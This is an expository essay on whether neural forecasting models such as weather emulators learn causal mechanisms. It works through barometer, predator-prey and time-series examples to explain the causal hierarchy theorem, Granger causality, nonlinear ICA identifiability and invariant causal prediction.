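# Do Forecasting Models Learn Causes? Prediction, Mechanism and the Standards for a Causal Claim

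## What it would mean for a forecasting model to learn a mechanism

A forecasting model is trained to predict later states or observations of a system from earlier ones. Neural networks of this kind now forecast the weather, the flow of fluids and the orbits of planets well. Their designers usually train them on records of how the system behaved, adjusting the network until its predictions fit, without writing in any laws of physics. A network trained this way may or may not also learn the causes at work in the system. This matters when someone wants more than a forecast, such as an estimate of how a hurricane would develop over a warmer sea.

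Discussions of the question often fail to separate four claims: that a model predicts a variable, that its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) encode a physical quantity, that the evidence rules out all but one causal structure, and that the model's forecasts stay accurate when someone changes the system from outside. The confusion comes partly from vocabulary. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that the popular label "world model" covers predictors, compressed representations and causal models.

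### Systems, states and forecasts

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, a population of foxes and rabbits, or the atmosphere. Its state is the set of quantities that, once known, make the past irrelevant to predicting the future. A pendulum's state is its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a bob at its lowest point may be swinging left or right. If x(t) is the state at time t, the rule has the form x(t+1) = F(x(t)), with a random term added where chance plays a part. Observers seldom have the whole state. As Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, an observation may be partial and noisy, and a forecaster has to infer the rest from earlier observations.

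GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is an example of a forecasting model. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes its small version, which has 36.7 million adjustable parameters and divides the globe into a one-degree grid, too coarse for medium-sized weather features. The model takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart. Each snapshot holds six quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at 13 levels of the atmosphere, along with surface quantities such as sea-level pressure. The model then predicts one snapshot, six hours after the last input, which is called a one-step forecast. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the output back in as if it were an observation and repeats the step. This is called a rollout, and a ten-day forecast takes forty steps.

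Weather networks are all trained in much the same way. *Towards a Foundation Model for the Martian Atmosphere* (2026) describes the network as a function f that turns the last two snapshots into a forecast of the next. Training adjusts the parameters of f to reduce a squared-error loss, which is the average of the weighted squared differences between forecast and outcome for every quantity at every grid point. Prediction pressure is the influence of this training objective on what a model learns.

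If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a weak storm spread across both tracks. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) reports that further training on rollouts has this effect. It lowers the error at long range but makes the forecasts smooth, so they resemble the mean of many separate forecasts. The squared-error loss also has no term for causes, so two networks with identical forecasts get identical scores, however they compute them.

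### Why prediction might teach the rule

The hope that a forecasting model will learn a mechanism rests on the model's limited size. A network has too few parameters to store millions of different weather situations one by one, so it does better to store what they have in common. A January day over the Atlantic and a July day over India share the physics of air and water. Learning the rule that generates these situations would then be the most compact way to predict them well.

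Information theory gives this some support. A forecaster who assigns an event probability p can record its occurrence in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions allow shorter records. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites the general result that any predictive model can serve as a compressor, and vice versa. Its example of compression at its best is Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, drew the strong conclusion for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word): "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) attributes the same premise to most current methods for learning a system's dynamics from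 prediction, and disputes it.

The argument is strongest where the cases vary widely and the rule is short, but it still has a gap, because a shorter description need not capture a mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a stenographer could shorten Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating it, and astronomy would gain nothing. Even Kepler's laws don't give a mechanism. They predict the position of Mars next year, but they contain no force, so they aren't enough to work out how Mars would move if the Sun were twice as heavy. Newton's law of gravitation does allow that calculation, and later experiments on orbit-predicting networks exploit this difference. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) states that accurate prediction does not, in general, imply that a model has recovered the hidden causal states behind the data. So the hope is a conjecture that, for particular systems and training sets, the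 simplest good predictor is the mechanism.

### A barometer and a storm

We need an exact notion of cause to say what would confirm the conjecture. A standard example in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) traces to Jeffrey in 1969, provides one. A fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also makes a storm more likely, so low readings precede storms without causing them. Air pressure is the common cause of both, and it is a hidden common cause if nobody measures it.

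A structural causal model writes such a situation down as a list of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes its variable from that variable's direct causes, usually with some randomness added. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, compare the assignments to lines in a computer program. For the barometer the program has three lines:

- pressure := whatever the wider weather brings
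- reading := pressure, plus instrument error
- storm := a chance event whose probability depends on pressure

The right-hand side of each line is a mechanism, the rule by which a variable's direct causes set its value (or its rate of change, in a system that evolves continuously). An intervention replaces a line. For example, pinning the barometer's needle at "low" replaces the second line with "reading := low" and leaves the other two unchanged. When a mechanism stays the same while other parts of the system change, it is called invariant.

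Suppose, using invented numbers, that pressure falls on one day in five, that a barometer is right on 95 percent of days whether or not pressure falls, and that storms follow 70 percent of the falls and 5 percent of the other days. A storm then follows 59 percent of low readings and 6 percent of the rest, so the barometer predicts storms very well. If someone pins the needle at "low" for a year, storms still arrive on 18 percent of days, their ordinary rate, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather. A forecaster who learned from the earlier years and still trusts the needle will put the chance of a storm at 59 percent every day, more than three times the actual rate.

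Woodward (2007) defines causation using this kind of experiment. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would leave X and Y correlated. The definition has to restrict what counts as an intervention. A fall in air pressure also changes the barometer's reading, and storms follow, so if that change counted as an intervention, the barometer would qualify as a cause of storms. The change must instead come from something that can affect the storm only through the reading, if at all, such as a technician with a pin.

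### Changing the state and changing the law

For systems that evolve in time, Peters and colleagues give each variable two assignments, a starting value and a differential equation for its rate of change. An intervention can replace either. Their running example is the Lotka–Volterra model of prey A and predators B:

- rate of change of A := k₁A − k₂AB
- rate of change of B := k₂AB − k₃B

Here k₁ is the rate at which prey reproduce, k₂ the rate at which predators turn prey into more predators, and k₃ the rate at which predators die. In the undisturbed system, k₁ is 0.1 and the predator population starts at 1.5. Releasing extra predators, so that their population starts at 2, is a state-setting intervention. The populations follow a new path, but the equations stay the same. Halving k₁ to 0.05 is a law-changing intervention, because it changes the prey equation. One physical change can alter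 several equations. Changing k₂, for example, alters both, because the hunting term appears in each. Holding a variable fixed combines both types of intervention, because it requires a new starting value and a new equation that sets the variable's rate of change to zero.

A forecasting model may be able to predict the effects of one type of intervention but not the other. A network trained on many populations, all with k₁ at 0.1, may forecast correctly after a release of predators, because the new state still follows the rule that generated the training data. If k₁ is halved, the populations follow a rule that was absent from the training data, and the network has no input for the change. Similarly, a GraphCast user can supply an altered atmosphere as the starting state, but the model has no input for the speed of the Earth's rotation.

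### Four claims and the evidence for each

The *prediction claim*, that one variable helps to forecast another, is the most modest. It requires that adding the first variable lower the forecast error on data not used in training. For the barometer, several years of readings and storms, with the last year kept back as a test, would establish it. The claim is about correlation, so it remains true even if air pressure explains the whole link between readings and storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes the sign of such a case, which philosophers call screening off. Once the pressure is known, the reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm.

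The *encoding claim* is about the network's internal activations. Suppose a network receives barometer readings, wind and humidity, but never the true pressure. Researchers can measure the pressure with a better instrument and train a probe, a simple model that predicts the pressure from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, pressure is an encoded variable. This result means little without a comparison, since a probe might do as well on the raw inputs or on an untrained network. Zhu also warns against confusing a learned representation with the underlying state, because the two need not match one to one.

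A network may encode a variable without using it. For example, it might encode the pressure in its activations but still compute the storm forecast from the needle. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers on language models have repeatedly found that a probe can read a concept with high accuracy even though pushing the activations in the corresponding direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Evidence that the network uses a variable requires an activation edit, a change to the activations in the middle of a forecast. If lowering the encoded pressure raises the forecast chance of a storm, the network uses the encoded pressure, at least in the cases tested.

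The *identification claim* says that the data, together with stated assumptions, narrow the causal structure down to one answer. It concerns the evidence, so a researcher can assess it before training any network. If someone has recorded only readings and storms, the three-line program above can explain the record, but so can a two-line program in which the reading is low at random on 23 percent of days and a low reading raises the chance of a storm from 6 percent to 59. The two programs are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same data when nobody intervenes. They give different results when the needle is pinned low, with storms on 18 percent of days in the three-line program and 59 percent in the two-line program. To identify the structure, a researcher must find evidence or defend an assumption that excludes one of them. Kori and Russo state the general requirement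 that any two candidate models that imply the same data may differ only in ways that don't matter for the intended use, such as the order in which they number their variables. A network can fit the record perfectly without this requirement being met, and even where the data do identify a structure, a researcher must still show that the network has learned it.

The *intervention claim* is that the model's forecasts are right when someone changes the system. The direct test is to make the change, either in the real system or in a simulator with known equations, and compare the result with the forecast. The way the data were collected can sometimes support the claim too. Kori and Russo consider models that take an action as an input and predict what follows. Such a prediction describes the effect of the action if two conditions hold. Every action of interest must have had some chance of occurring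 in every state, and either the people who gathered the data chose actions at random or no unmeasured factor influenced both action and outcome once the state is given. Without those conditions, the prediction is "only a predictive conditional". In the barometer case, a technician could pin needles on randomly chosen days and mark those days in the training data. A network that predicts the marked days well would then be correctly predicting what happens when needles are pinned.

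However, a correct answer to a single intervention is weak evidence of a causal model. A network that receives the pressure directly and never uses the barometer would pass the pinned-needle test without representing how barometers work. Passing is stronger evidence when the test includes more interventions of different kinds, especially changes to the pressure itself.

### Editing a network and intervening on the world

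Activation edits are interventions on the network in the strict sense, because they replace a step in its computation. According to Joshi and colleagues, an edit that alters the output supports the claim that changing this component changes this behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the component is *the* mechanism of the behaviour, or that the effect will recur elsewhere.

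Changing a quantity encoded inside a forecasting network can show how the network uses it, but not whether that quantity affects the weather. Suppose one network forecasts storms from its encoding of air pressure, and another from its encoding of a barometer reading. If a researcher lowers the encoded value in either network, the forecast chance of a storm jumps. Both results correctly show what the networks do, but only the first network's dependence matches a cause in the atmosphere. Telling the two cases apart requires an experiment with a real barometer needle, or other evidence about how storms respond to pressure and to barometers.

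Researchers can also alter the network's starting state instead of editing its activations, for example by deepening a low over the Atlantic in today's atmosphere. The resulting forecast is what the model predicts would follow from an intervention that set the atmosphere to that state. Researchers must then check the forecast against observations or a simulator built from the physical equations to learn whether the atmosphere would have behaved the same way.

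## Why accurate forecasts can leave the causes undetermined

The two barometer programs described a single day. Data collected over time show which variable moves first and allow thousands of forecasts to be checked, but time order and accuracy together still don't settle what causes what. A small example with exact numbers shows why.

### Two models with the same data

Each of two models generates a pair of measured series, X and Y. All the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero. In Model A, a variable Z that nobody measures takes a fresh random value at every step, with variance 1. It reaches X one step later and Y two steps later:

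- X(t) := Z(t−1)
- Y(t+1) := Z(t−1) + noise of variance 0.01

Model B has no Z. Here X takes the fresh random value and acts on Y directly:

- X(t) := fresh noise of variance 1
- Y(t+1) := X(t) + noise of variance 0.01

Models A and B are observationally equivalent. In Model A, X(t) always equals Z(t−1), so Y(t+1) equals X(t) plus the small noise, exactly as in Model B. In both models, X is a series of independent draws with variance 1. The joint distribution of X and Y is therefore the same under both models, and no statistical test on a record of X and Y can distinguish the models, however long the record is.

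Both models also have the same best forecaster, which predicts that Y(t+1) will equal X(t). The variance of Y is 1.01, and the forecast does not account for 0.01 of it, so R², the share of the variance that the forecast accounts for, is 1 − 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99.

Suppose an experimenter sets X(t) to 3. In Model B, Y(t+1) then has a mean of 3. In Model A, the intervention replaces the equation for X but does not change Z, so Y(t+1) keeps its usual mean of 0. A network trained on the record forecasts 3 in both cases. Its expected squared error stays at 0.01 if Model B is true but rises to 10.01 if Model A is true.

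Unusual values do not cause this failure. In a record of a million steps, X exceeds 3 about 1,350 times, and the forecasts are as accurate then as at other times. A larger network or a longer record wouldn't help, because the forecaster is already the best possible one. A single experiment that sets X to 3 is nearly enough to tell the two models apart, because Y then lands within 0.3 of 3 on 99.7 percent of occasions in Model B and on only 0.3 percent in Model A.

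### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that the example is the normal case and does not depend on carefully chosen equations. The paper follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions into three layers. Layer 1 concerns what an observer would see, layer 2 what would happen if someone intervened, and layer 3 what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every causal model that agrees with the true model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the layers almost never collapse, meaning that a collapse has zero probability in a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models.

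For the step from observation to intervention, the result has no exceptions. Whatever the true model is, some rival implies the same observations but different results for at least some interventions. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, the proof builds the rival by removing the links between them and making them all depend on one hidden variable. Model A differs from Model B in much the same way.

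Even when two variables are independent in the record, a rival causal model can fit that record and still include an effect of one on the other. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery look like two unrelated coin flips. In one model the treatment does nothing, and half the patients would recover if everyone received it. In the rival model, a quarter of all patients would recover only if treated, but they never receive the treatment in the ordinary course of things. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate to three quarters.

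Observational data can even suggest the opposite of an intervention's actual effect. In another of their examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones, but 25 percent of patients would survive if everyone took the drug and 40 percent if nobody did. The drug appears to help in the observational data because doctors in the example give it mostly to patients who benefit from it.

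Versions of the result also cover processes with many steps. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that observations never determine all the effects of interventions, even in models with infinitely many variables, which time series often require. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a proof for sequences of actions, such as a course of treatment. If some people in the record did not follow a given sequence, a rival model can change what that sequence would have done for them and still reproduce the record exactly, because the record does not contain their outcomes under that sequence.

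Causal inference is still possible under the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that many celebrated results in the field give conditions under which observations, combined with some assumptions, are enough to answer causal questions. Ibeling and Icard note that observations alone identify the whole model if the equations are linear, the noise is continuous but does not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. In the example above, the known time order and the assumption that X and Y have no hidden common cause together rule out Model A. But the record can't confirm that assumption, because Model A fits it perfectly. Support for the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the system works, or from an experiment.

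### Granger causality

Researchers who work with time series often use a test that the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. According to *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, X "Granger-causes" Y if the histories of all the measured variables predict Y's future better than the same histories without X. The usual version fits a linear equation,

Y(t+1) = c + α₀X(t) + α₁X(t−1) + … + β₀Y(t) + β₁Y(t−1) + … + noise,

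with similar terms for any other measured variables. X Granger-causes Y if at least one of the α coefficients is not zero.

In both models, successive values of Y are independent, so its past values don't help predict it, and a forecast without X has an error variance of 1.01. Adding X reduces this to 0.01, so X Granger-causes Y in both models, although it affects Y only in Model B. Granger causality is a form of the prediction claim that also requires X to improve on what the other measured variables already predict. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) gives researchers who study brain signals the same warning about common causes.

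Granger's original definition was more demanding. *Qualitative Approximations to Causality* notes that it compared forecasts given "all the information in the universe up to time t", and criticizes later users for often replacing the universe with whatever they had measured. In Model A, the wider definition correctly rules out X as a cause of Y, because X adds nothing to the forecast once Z is known. But it also wrongly rules out Z, because X is a perfect copy of Z and so Z adds nothing once X is known. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes the same problem in a system of two variables that copy each other at every step. Each variable's own past already contains everything the other could contribute, so the test misses two real causes. In Model A, a little independent noise in X would allow the test to identify Z as the cause. Measurement noise is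 less helpful, because it can create false links as well as hide real ones.

Coarse sampling causes further errors, even when every variable is recorded. Suppose two quantities, V and W, change once an hour, and each new value is 0.8 times the *other* quantity's last value plus fresh noise of variance 1. In a second system, each new value is 0.8 times the quantity's *own* last value plus the same kind of noise, so V and W never interact. Readings taken every two hours can't distinguish the systems. In the interacting system, V's influence passes to W and back within two hours. In both systems, V(t+2) is 0.64V(t) plus noise of variance 1.64, and the same holds for W. A Granger test on these readings shows no link between V and W, though in the interacting system each is the other's only cause.

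Skipped steps can also make links appear that don't exist. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, describe a system in which one variable influences another only through a third. When every second step is missing, the influence looks direct, and someone who wanted to control the outcome would wrongly conclude that they had to intervene on two variables instead of one. A variable's value at a skipped step may also affect two others at the next recorded step, making it a hidden common cause even though the variable is recorded at other times. Hyttinen and colleagues also report a 2013 result by Danks and Plis that the causal structure at the true time scale is in general undetermined, even with unlimited data and a known, small gap between readings. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*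 (2023) gives the practical example of brain scans, where a disease can progress much faster than scans are taken.

Stronger assumptions can partly solve this problem. *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data* (2015) shows that Granger's method and an extension that allows for effects within a single step both fail on coarsely sampled data. But *Causal discovery and inference* explains that monthly causal relations can in theory be recovered from quarterly data if the relations are linear and the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* identifies the entire structure without assuming a particular form for the equations, by using some variables as proxies for others. Such methods are designed to find the hourly rule behind the two-hourly record, whereas the training of an ordinary forecasting model rewards only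 the two-hourly forecast.

### What a forecaster can do with the whole state

Defenders of forecasting models can reasonably reply that the problem in Model A came from an unmeasured variable, and that physical scientists often measure far more than two series. If the data contain the whole state of the system, an accurate forecast from a state is also an accurate forecast of what would happen if someone *set* the system to that state.

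The derivation is short. Let S(t) be the state, and let S(t+1) := F(S(t), N), where N is fresh noise, independent of S(t). For any state s that occurs in the data:

- After an observer *sees* S(t) = s, the next state has the distribution of F(s, N), because N is independent of S(t).
- After an experimenter *sets* S(t) to s, the next state again has the distribution of F(s, N), because the intervention changes neither F nor N.

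The two distributions are identical, and the same argument applies at each later step. The argument assumes that mechanisms are invariant, an assumption Peters and colleagues build into structural causal models.

The reply is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem allows for hidden common causes, whereas the derivation excludes them by assuming that N is independent of S(t). When a system's state is fully recorded, a network that wasn't designed to represent causes can therefore answer a large and useful class of causal questions. This helps with a real system to the extent that the law stays the same, the data include the states of interest, and no part of the state is missing.

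A model that fits every observation can still be wrong about what happens when the law governing a system changes. Suppose the prey's reproduction rate in the Lotka–Volterra model depends on rainfall, and rainfall stayed at its normal level throughout the record. The rate might be 0.1 times rainfall, measured as a fraction of normal, or 0.1 times the *square* of rainfall. Both rules give 0.1 at normal rainfall, but if rainfall halves, one gives 0.05 and the other 0.025. Even a complete record of both populations can't distinguish the rules, because rainfall never varied. An agent that must perform well under many such changes faces a stricter requirement, and theorems about such agents have stronger conclusions.

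Holding a variable fixed raises the same problem, because it replaces the rule for that variable. The interacting and non-interacting versions of V and W give the same results two hours after someone sets V to 3 for an instant. But if someone holds V at 3 for the whole two hours, W then has a mean of 2.4 in the interacting version and is unaffected in the other. A forecaster trained on readings two hours apart can pass every test of momentary changes without containing any information about what happens when a variable is held fixed.

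Even when the data include every variable, they may lack the combinations of values needed to identify the cause. Suppose that somebody starts to measure Z in Model A and gives a network both X(t) and Z(t−1) to forecast Y(t+1). The two inputs are always equal, so the network can use any weighted average wX + (1−w)Z and the forecast error is the same. If an experimenter then sets X to 3 when Z is 0, the network forecasts 3w. The right answer is 0, but w = 0 fits the training data no better than any other weight, because X and Z never differed in those data.

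Data from natural systems can also miss many possible states. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the predator and prey numbers of an undisturbed population follow a single closed loop. A network trained on one such population has data only from that loop, and releasing extra predators usually moves the system off it. The network then has to extrapolate, and two networks that are equally accurate on the loop may do so differently.

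The remaining condition, that no part of the state is missing, is the hardest to check. Forecasters often use past observations to make up for missing variables. For example, two successive positions of a pendulum reveal its velocity. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes a theorem by Takens that generalises this idea. If an ant walks over a doughnut along a path with no randomness, enough successive measurements of its distance from the start will almost always determine where on the doughnut it is. This explains why a network can forecast well from partial observations.

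A model that forecasts accurately from past observations can still fail when somebody intervenes on those observations. Suppose that a network infers a pendulum's velocity from its last two positions, and somebody shifts the bob ten centimetres between them without changing its speed. The two positions are now far apart, so the network infers a high velocity and its forecast is wrong, even though it forecasts undisturbed pendulums very well. The past positions reliably indicate the hidden velocity only if nobody interferes. A GraphCast user who alters only the later of the two input snapshots may create a similar mismatch.

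Missing variables are a particular problem when the record includes human decisions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, acts, and receives a reward. It constructs two such processes that produce the same statistical relationships among recorded states, actions and rewards, but different results when someone sets the action from outside. This can happen when an unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome, a case that Kori and Russo's conditions exclude. A data column labelled "state" may not contain every variable the derivation needs.

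### When the network has to construct its own variables

In the examples so far, researchers chose the variables and measured them. A network that learns from satellite images instead receives millions of pixel values. The quantities that matter are latent variables, which help generate the data but don't appear in them. Even a network that models the images well may not find the right latent variables.

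Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) studies this problem in a simplified form. It assumes that independent latent variables s = (s₁, s₂, ...) produce the observations x through an unknown, invertible function, x = f(s), which may be highly curved. The aim is to recover s from x alone. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) calls such a model identifiable if the distribution of the observations uniquely determines its parameters. It also notes that Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the model is not identifiable without additional structure, since it has infinitely many solutions with "no trivial relation with each other".

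A special case makes the reason clear. Suppose that the images depend on temperature s₁ and humidity s₂, and that the two are independent, with bell-curve distributions of variance 1 in suitable units. Define two new quantities:

- m₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
- m₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Like the variables in s, the two variables in m are independent, follow bell curves and have variance 1. Because m determines s, any function that produces the images from s has a counterpart that produces them from m. A network that represents m therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that represents s. The same holds for every other rotation of the two axes, so there are infinitely many alternatives. If the latent variables don't follow bell curves, a modeller can stretch each one until it does, rotate them, and then reverse the stretching.

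The choice of latent variables doesn't affect the fit, but it changes what intervening on one of them means. Raising s₁ by one unit warms the air, while raising m₁ by one unit with m₂ fixed raises temperature and humidity by 0.71 units each. A researcher who mistook m₁ for temperature would therefore overlook the change in humidity when describing the intervention.

The order of observations in time can help identify the true variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) reviews methods that use the way each latent variable depends on its own past. Suppose that temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with its value a day earlier, and humidity only 0.1. The true variables remain independent of each other across days, but m₁ tomorrow has a correlation of 0.4 with m₂ today, which shows that m₁ and m₂ are mixtures. If temperature and humidity had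 the same correlation with their own past, that 0.4 would be zero and would no longer reveal the mixing. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (2024) also lists changes in the variables' statistics over time as a usable source of information.

To benefit from this clue, a method has to search for components that stay independent over time. Forecasting models learn from sequences, but minimizing ordinary forecast error doesn't involve that search. A sufficiently flexible network can forecast tomorrow's images from m as accurately as from s.

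Another approach is to restrict the function f. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions on the mixing process alone, such as sparsity, can be enough to recover the latent variables up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. For example, a researcher would obtain temperature and humidity as separate variables, but wouldn't know which was which and may get the logarithm of one of them. A few thermometer measurements would resolve this mild ambiguity.

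Data from several experimental conditions can provide information that a single record lacks. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies a version of nonlinear ICA in which every observation has an auxiliary label, such as its time segment or experimental condition. The method can recover the latent variables, up to the same mild ambiguity, if they are independent within each condition and their distributions differ enough between conditions.

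In the temperature example, suppose an experiment quadruples the variance of temperature and leaves humidity alone. Temperature and humidity are still independent, but m₁ and m₂ now have a correlation of 0.6, so comparing the two conditions shows that m₁ and m₂ are mixtures. The experiment has to affect the two variables differently. If it quadrupled both variances, m₁ and m₂ would remain independent and the comparison wouldn't show that they are mixtures. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language models. If the sentiment and topic of texts always change together in the data, the quantities that a method identifies won't correspond to sentiment or topic separately.

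Real causes are harder to recover than this example suggests, because they usually influence one another, as temperature and humidity do. A method then has to find both the variables and the links between them. According to Joshi and colleagues, this typically requires data from several interventions on the latent variables. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Longer observation would likewise never distinguish Model A from Model B, so researchers have built methods that compare a system's behaviour across several experimental settings.

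## Testing a causal claim by its stability across experiments

These methods rely on the invariance of mechanisms. A formula that describes a variable's mechanism should keep its coefficients when another part of the system changes, whereas a formula that fits for some other reason may not. Researchers can therefore take several formulas that fit equally well in one experimental condition or regime and check which still fit in another with the same coefficients.

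### Causal kinetic models

The Lotka–Volterra model of prey A and predators B, with its starting values and differential equations, is an example of what Peters and colleagues call a causal kinetic model. The variables on the right-hand side of an equation are the parents, or direct causes, of the variable on the left. With dA/dt and dB/dt for the rates of change, the two equations are:

- dA/dt := k₁A − k₂AB
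- dB/dt := k₂AB − k₃B

Each population is a parent of the other and of itself. Many causal models without a time dimension rule out such loops, but a causal kinetic model allows them if the equations and starting values determine a single path.

In the stochastic version, random noise affects the system as well as the measurements. Over a short time Δ, each variable changes by a random amount that roughly follows a bell curve, with a mean of Δ times the right-hand side of the equation and a variance proportional to Δ.

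### Two formulas for the same predators

In this model every prey animal that a predator eats becomes one new predator, so the hunting term k₂AB appears in both equations with opposite signs. Adding the equations removes it, and rearranging the result gives a second formula for the predators:

- predator equation: dB/dt = k₂AB − k₃B
- rival formula: dB/dt = k₁A − dA/dt − k₃B

The rival formula subtracts the growth of the prey population (dA/dt) from prey births (k₁A) to get the number of prey eaten, which equals the number of predators born. Because the formula follows from the model's own equations, it fits every path of the two populations perfectly as long as k₁ and k₃ keep their values, so a record from a single setting gives no reason to prefer one formula over the other.

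Suppose that A is 1.5, B is 2, k₁ is 0.1, and k₂ and k₃ are both 0.05. Prey births add 0.15 per unit of time and predators eat 0.15, so the prey population is momentarily constant. The predators gain 0.15 through births and lose 0.1 through deaths, so their population grows by 0.05 per unit of time. Both formulas give this answer.

If k₁ falls to 0.05, prey births drop to 0.075. The predators still eat 0.15, so dA/dt is now −0.075. Predators still grow at 0.05, and the predator equation gives this rate with its old coefficients. The rival formula with its old coefficient gives 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.075 − 0.1 = 0.125, two and a half times the true rate. The prey are declining because fewer are born, but using the rival formula means counting the missing births as prey that predators ate.

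If a researcher refits the rival to data from the new setting, it fits perfectly again, with a coefficient of 0.05 on A instead of 0.1. A good fit in each setting separately therefore doesn't show that a model is causal. The test is whether the same coefficients fit in every setting, and for the rival no compromise between the two values does. A coefficient of 0.075, for example, gives a growth rate of 0.0125 in the old setting and 0.0875 in the new one, when the correct rate is 0.05 in both.

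The result depends on which part of the system changes. For each change, the table shows the same moment, when A is 1.5 and B is 2. Both formulas keep their old coefficients.

| Change | True growth rate of predators | Predator equation | Rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| k₁ (prey reproduction) halved | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| k₂ (hunting) doubled | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
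| k₃ (predator deaths) doubled | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the hunting rate k₂ doubles, the correct equation fails and the rival passes, because the rival doesn't contain k₂ and picks up the change through the faster decline of the prey. A researcher who compared only populations with different hunting rates would therefore reject the mechanism and keep the accounting formula. A change in k₂ is not an admissible test of the predator equation because it changes the rule being tested, and invariance only requires a rule to survive changes made elsewhere. A change in k₃ is inadmissible for the same reason. Releasing extra predators is admissible but uninformative, since both formulas hold for every state. Of the changes considered here, only the one in k₁ is both admissible and able to distinguish the two formulas.

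### Searching for the causes of a target

The predator example started from the correct equation. More often, researchers have a list of measured variables and don't know which are causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that uses invariance to search such a list for causes.

The method needs one target variable and data from at least two settings. Its main version assumes that the target is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise, and that the weights and the distribution of the noise are the same in every setting. The noise must also be independent of the direct causes, which excludes a hidden common cause of the target and one of its causes. The other variables can behave differently from one setting to the next, and nobody needs to know what made them differ. The search goes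 as follows:

1. For every subset of the measured variables, including the empty one, predict the target from that subset and test whether the weights and the size of the errors are the same in all settings.
2. Discard the subsets that fail, and report the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose, for example, that rainfall R raises the level L of a river, and that the river in turn raises the water W in a nearby well. In suitable units:

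- L := R + noise of variance 1
- W := L + noise of variance 1

Rainfall has a variance of 1 in the dry season and 4 in the wet season, and nothing else differs. A researcher who wants to know the causes of the river level gets these results:

| Predictors | Dry season | Wet season | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | No |
| Rainfall | weight 1, error variance 1 | the same | Yes |
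| Well | weight 0.67, error variance 0.67 | weight 0.83, error variance 0.83 | No |
| Rainfall and well | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | the same | Yes |

Two subsets pass the stability test, and rainfall is the only variable in both, so the method correctly reports rainfall as a cause. The subset that includes the well also gives the most accurate predictions, so a researcher who chose the best stable predictor would have picked it, even though the well has no influence on the river. That subset passes because neither season changed how the well fills.

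If its test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5 percent of the time, the method reports false causes in at most 5 percent of applications, however uninformative the settings are. This is because the true set of direct causes passes with a probability of at least 95 percent, and whenever it passes, all the reported variables belong to it. If the settings are too similar, too many subsets pass and the method reports few causes or none. With only one setting, the empty subset always passes because there is nothing to compare it with, so the method reports no causes. A Granger test on the same record might well have indicated a cause, as it did for both Model A and Model B.

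The method reports more causes when the settings are more varied. In their 2015 paper, Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with bell-curve noise, one experiment on each variable other than the target is enough to find every direct cause, as long as each experiment sets its variable to a value other than its usual mean. To see why that condition is needed, suppose that the target is X₁ + X₂ + noise, and that X₂ is −X₁ plus fresh noise with the same distribution as X₁, whose mean is zero. The effect of X₁ through X₂ then cancels its direct effect. If one experiment holds X₁ at zero and another holds X₂ at zero, the target has the same distribution in both experiments as in the undisturbed system. The empty subset therefore passes, and the method misses both causes.

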